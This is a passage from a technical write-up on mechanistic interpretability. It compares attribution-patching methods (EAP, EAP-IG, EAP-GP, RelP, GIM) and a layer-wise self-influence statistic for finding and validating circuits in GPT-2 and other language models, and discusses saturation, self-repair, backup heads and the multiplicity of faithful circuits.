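The two heads in the second row are in layers 2 and 4, the same layers where EAP-IG and EAP peak. This overlap is weak support for the peaks, because the task depends on the information these heads copy to one position, the word after the first "Andrew", while the peaks raise every word's score. The Christina sentence also needs this copying but has no peaks.

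Patching could show with little effort whether self-influence tracks causal effect. EAP-IG's layer 2 scores are 20 to 22 times higher in the Danielle sentence than in the Christina sentence, so if they track causal effect, patching layer 2 should do far more damage in the Danielle sentence. Patching could also test the two methods against each other on that sentence, where layer 2 matters most according to EAP-IG's scores and layer 4 according to EAP's.

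Wang and colleagues' results suggest that both predictions are wrong, because the heads that write the answer are in layers 9 and 10. But their circuit includes only attention heads, and the MLPs in layers 2 and 4 might have effects that the table doesn't show.

### Comparing profiles with faithfulness

The second experiment needs many circuits that differ in faithfulness but have the same number of edges. Otherwise size would confound the comparison, because adding edges usually makes a circuit more faithful and also brings more weights into its profile. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang and colleagues provide a suitable set. They kept 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, or about 810, and measured normalised faithfulness on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task about completing a year with a later one:

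| Method | IOI | Greater-Than | Running time on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

EAP-IG's straight path crosses saturated regions, where the gradient is almost zero. To avoid these regions, EAP-GP moves the activation at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output for the corrupted activation. Four or five steps were enough, and adding more sometimes made the circuit less faithful.

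A useful self-influence statistic would rank the three methods correctly on IOI and show much smaller differences between them on Greater-Than. It would also have to do this on other tasks and models, since three circuits can easily fall into the right order by chance.

One reason to expect it to fail is that SICAF scores a circuit through the weights of its heads and MLPs, and edges have no weights of their own. Suppose two circuits contain the same heads and MLPs, but one lacks the edge that carries information about the repeated name. If the gradients come from the whole model, both circuits have identical self-influence scores in every layer. But their faithfulness could differ greatly, because the test puts corrupted values on the missing edge. This could also explain why EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL gave every token the same score in several layers.

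Self-influence also has the weakness that EAP-GP is meant to fix. In the earlier example with the loss (a − 1)², the clean run gives a gradient of zero for every weight used to compute a, so the self-influence is zero, like the EAP score.

### When attention hides an effect

Saturation makes gradients misleading but doesn't affect patching, whereas attention can make both misleading. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) describes a form of self-repair, in which a model compensates for the removal of one of its parts. Suppose a head gives three positions attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, so the output is still 1. Removing both drops the output to 0.

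The gradient misses this too. If $a_j$ is the attention score of position j before the softmax, $s_j$ its attention weight and $v_j$ its value, then the derivative of the output o is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j \Big( v_j - \sum_k s_k v_k \Big)$$

For the first position, this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The gradient with respect to the weights that produce the attention score is then zero, so self-influence assigns them no credit either. In IOI, this could happen when a head attends to both copies of "John" and reads nearly the same information from each.

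GIM doesn't change the forward pass, but it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature for the backward pass, which spreads the attention more evenly. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, a temperature of 2 more than triples the gradient for the first position. GIM also holds the scale in layer normalisation fixed and divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two variables.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and found it the most consistently faithful of the gradient methods they compared for scoring input tokens. When scoring the internal parts of Llama-3.2 1B, GIM was clearly the best in early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late layers. A method's faithfulness can therefore vary with depth, which a single figure for the whole circuit would hide.

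Edin and colleagues could not show that GIM works because it corrects for self-repair, since changing the temperature has other effects. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the temperature change sometimes made the results worse. This model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the others, which would make g·g about 10,000 times larger. Self-influence might have helped detect the problem, but this is only one model, and they could not establish that the large gradients caused the worse results.

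### When backup heads hide an effect

The backup heads in the IOI circuit cause a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the usual name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and measured an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the backups are more important than the heads they replace.

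To prevent compensation, they hold some of the later components at their clean values during the patch. Nobody knows in advance which components would compensate, so the method averages over many random choices of which to hold. The usual heads then had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Edin and colleagues argue that the usual heads should rank higher, because a component that contributes only after another has been removed deserves no credit for the original output. Components that do contribute to it share responsibility, like two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at once, even if either shot alone would have killed him.

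So step 3 of the experiment should include runs with later components held fixed. Otherwise a self-influence score that correctly ranked the usual heads first would appear to be wrong. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues searched for circuits this way, fixing all eligible components gave worse circuits on GPT-2 and Llama.

Their results also show that any score without a sign is at a disadvantage. They ranked heads by several methods, removed the top-ranked ones, and summarised the damage to the task on a scale where 1 means as much damage as removing every head. Averaged over three models and five tasks, EAP scored 0.56 when they kept the signs of its scores and 0.39 when they ranked by size alone. For exact patching of single heads, the figures were 0.64 and 0.56. Ranking by size mixes heads that support the right answer with heads that oppose it. Self-influence can't separate the two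 groups, because it is never negative when H is positive definite.

### Replacing the gradient

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method, RelP, keeps EAP's basic formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back through a network. It does this by treating some factors as constants during the backward pass. For example, GPT-2's MLPs use the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −0.75, the output is −0.17 and the slope is almost zero. If patching changes x to 0, the output rises by 0.17, but a gradient method predicts almost no change. RelP holds Φ at its original value of 0.227 and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17.

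The prediction is exact only because the new value of x is 0. If patching changed x to 1, the output would rise by 1.01 and RelP would predict a rise of 0.40, which is still closer than the gradient's prediction of zero.

Ordinary attribution patching scores nodes the way EAP scores edges. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its scores had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP needs no more passes through the model than EAP, but the user has to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

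The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. One reason may be that RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so it leaves out a component's effect on where later heads attend. The IOI heads in layers 7 and 8 work through that effect. GIM, by contrast, is designed to strengthen the signal that passes through the attention weights.

### Can a layer statistic predict usefulness?

A layer profile would be valuable if some number computed from it predicted a practical result. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested this idea for training-data influence, which is a different problem from finding circuits. Earlier work had recommended the embedding layer for influence scores because gradients there cancel least. Cancellation is the sum of the sizes of the examples' gradients divided by the size of the net change in the weights. If two examples have gradients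 of 3 and −2.9, the sizes sum to 5.9 and the net change is 0.1, so cancellation is 59.

Vitel and Chhabra added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models on them. They computed each training example's influence on a validation set, separately for the embeddings, four groups of layers and the classification head. Then they removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, with ten random seeds per setting. These layers did best, counting from 0:

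| Model | Best layers | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 18–23 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 4–7 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 7–13 (tied with 0–6 for one method) | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 8–15 | 32 |

On Llama, even the best layers did no better than removing examples at random. On Mistral, the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%.

Cancellation barely predicted final accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.4 to 0.3 depending on the model and the influence method. The noise detection rate, the share of wrong labels that the filtering removes, was a better predictor, with correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. When the scores were averaged, the range was 0.4 to 0.7. The highest correlations came from a voting scheme in which each validation example votes for the training examples it ranks lowest. With this scheme, correlations ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 for four of the five influence methods and from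 0.2 to 0.7 for the fifth.

The method of combining scores also changed which layers looked best. Mistral's classification head ranked twelfth for TracIn with averaging but tied for first with voting. A claim that one layer is the most informative may therefore depend on how the scores were combined.

The noise detection rate works because the researchers planted the errors and know where they are. Cancellation, like a self-influence profile, doesn't require that knowledge. Cancellation had a plausible rationale but failed when someone compared it with the outcome.

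### Several faithful circuits for one task

Even a strong correlation with faithfulness would be weaker evidence than it seems if a task has many faithful circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits while penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. In one pair, with all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96. That is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined, about twice what two random selections of those sizes would share.

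EAP's circuits were unstable as well. Changing only the names in the sentences changed which edges EAP selected, although the task stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. A likely explanation is that without any input to its queries and keys, the head attends to all positions equally, so it lowers the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, without any of the attention patterns in the hand-made circuit.

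This example also shows that accuracy is a lenient test. The circuit's answer counts as correct whether the right name's logit is ahead by 0.1 or by 3.5. To score well on normalised faithfulness, a circuit must also reproduce the size of the logit difference, so fewer circuits would pass.

Circuits may also be only weakly specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But for circuits extracted with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

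Most of this lack of specificity seems to come from MLPs that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLPs. This is a particular problem for self-influence because an MLP in GPT-2 small has more than 20 times as many weights as a head. A profile computed from such a circuit could mostly reflect weights that have little to do with names.

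Circuits made of individual neurons instead of whole MLPs and heads were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points. But they varied from one example to the next, and the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The circuits also depended on the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

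A faithful circuit can combine unrelated mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition.

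They then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that worked in both directions. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants did. Sentences with the same task label may therefore have different profiles for a good reason. That could help explain why the Christina sentence lacks the peaks of the other two, but not why EAP and EAP-IG put the peak in different layers for the same sentence.

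Faithfulness is still worth measuring because it shows what the model does when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. If the logit difference collapses, the circuit is not enough to explain the behaviour, even if many other circuits would have passed. Chen and colleagues likewise regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to calling any one of them *the* mechanism. Reporting more than one number can reduce some of the other weaknesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure how much removing a circuit damages its own task, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG did well on the first measure for four of five tasks, but three of its circuits did more damage to other tasks than to their own.

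The existence of several faithful circuits is a more serious problem for self-influence, which can serve as a sanity check only if every faithful method must produce the same layer profile. Chen and colleagues' circuits are equally accurate but distribute their edges very differently across the layers, especially the edges into the middle MLPs. If such circuits also have different self-influence profiles, a check that requires one profile would wrongly reject some of them.
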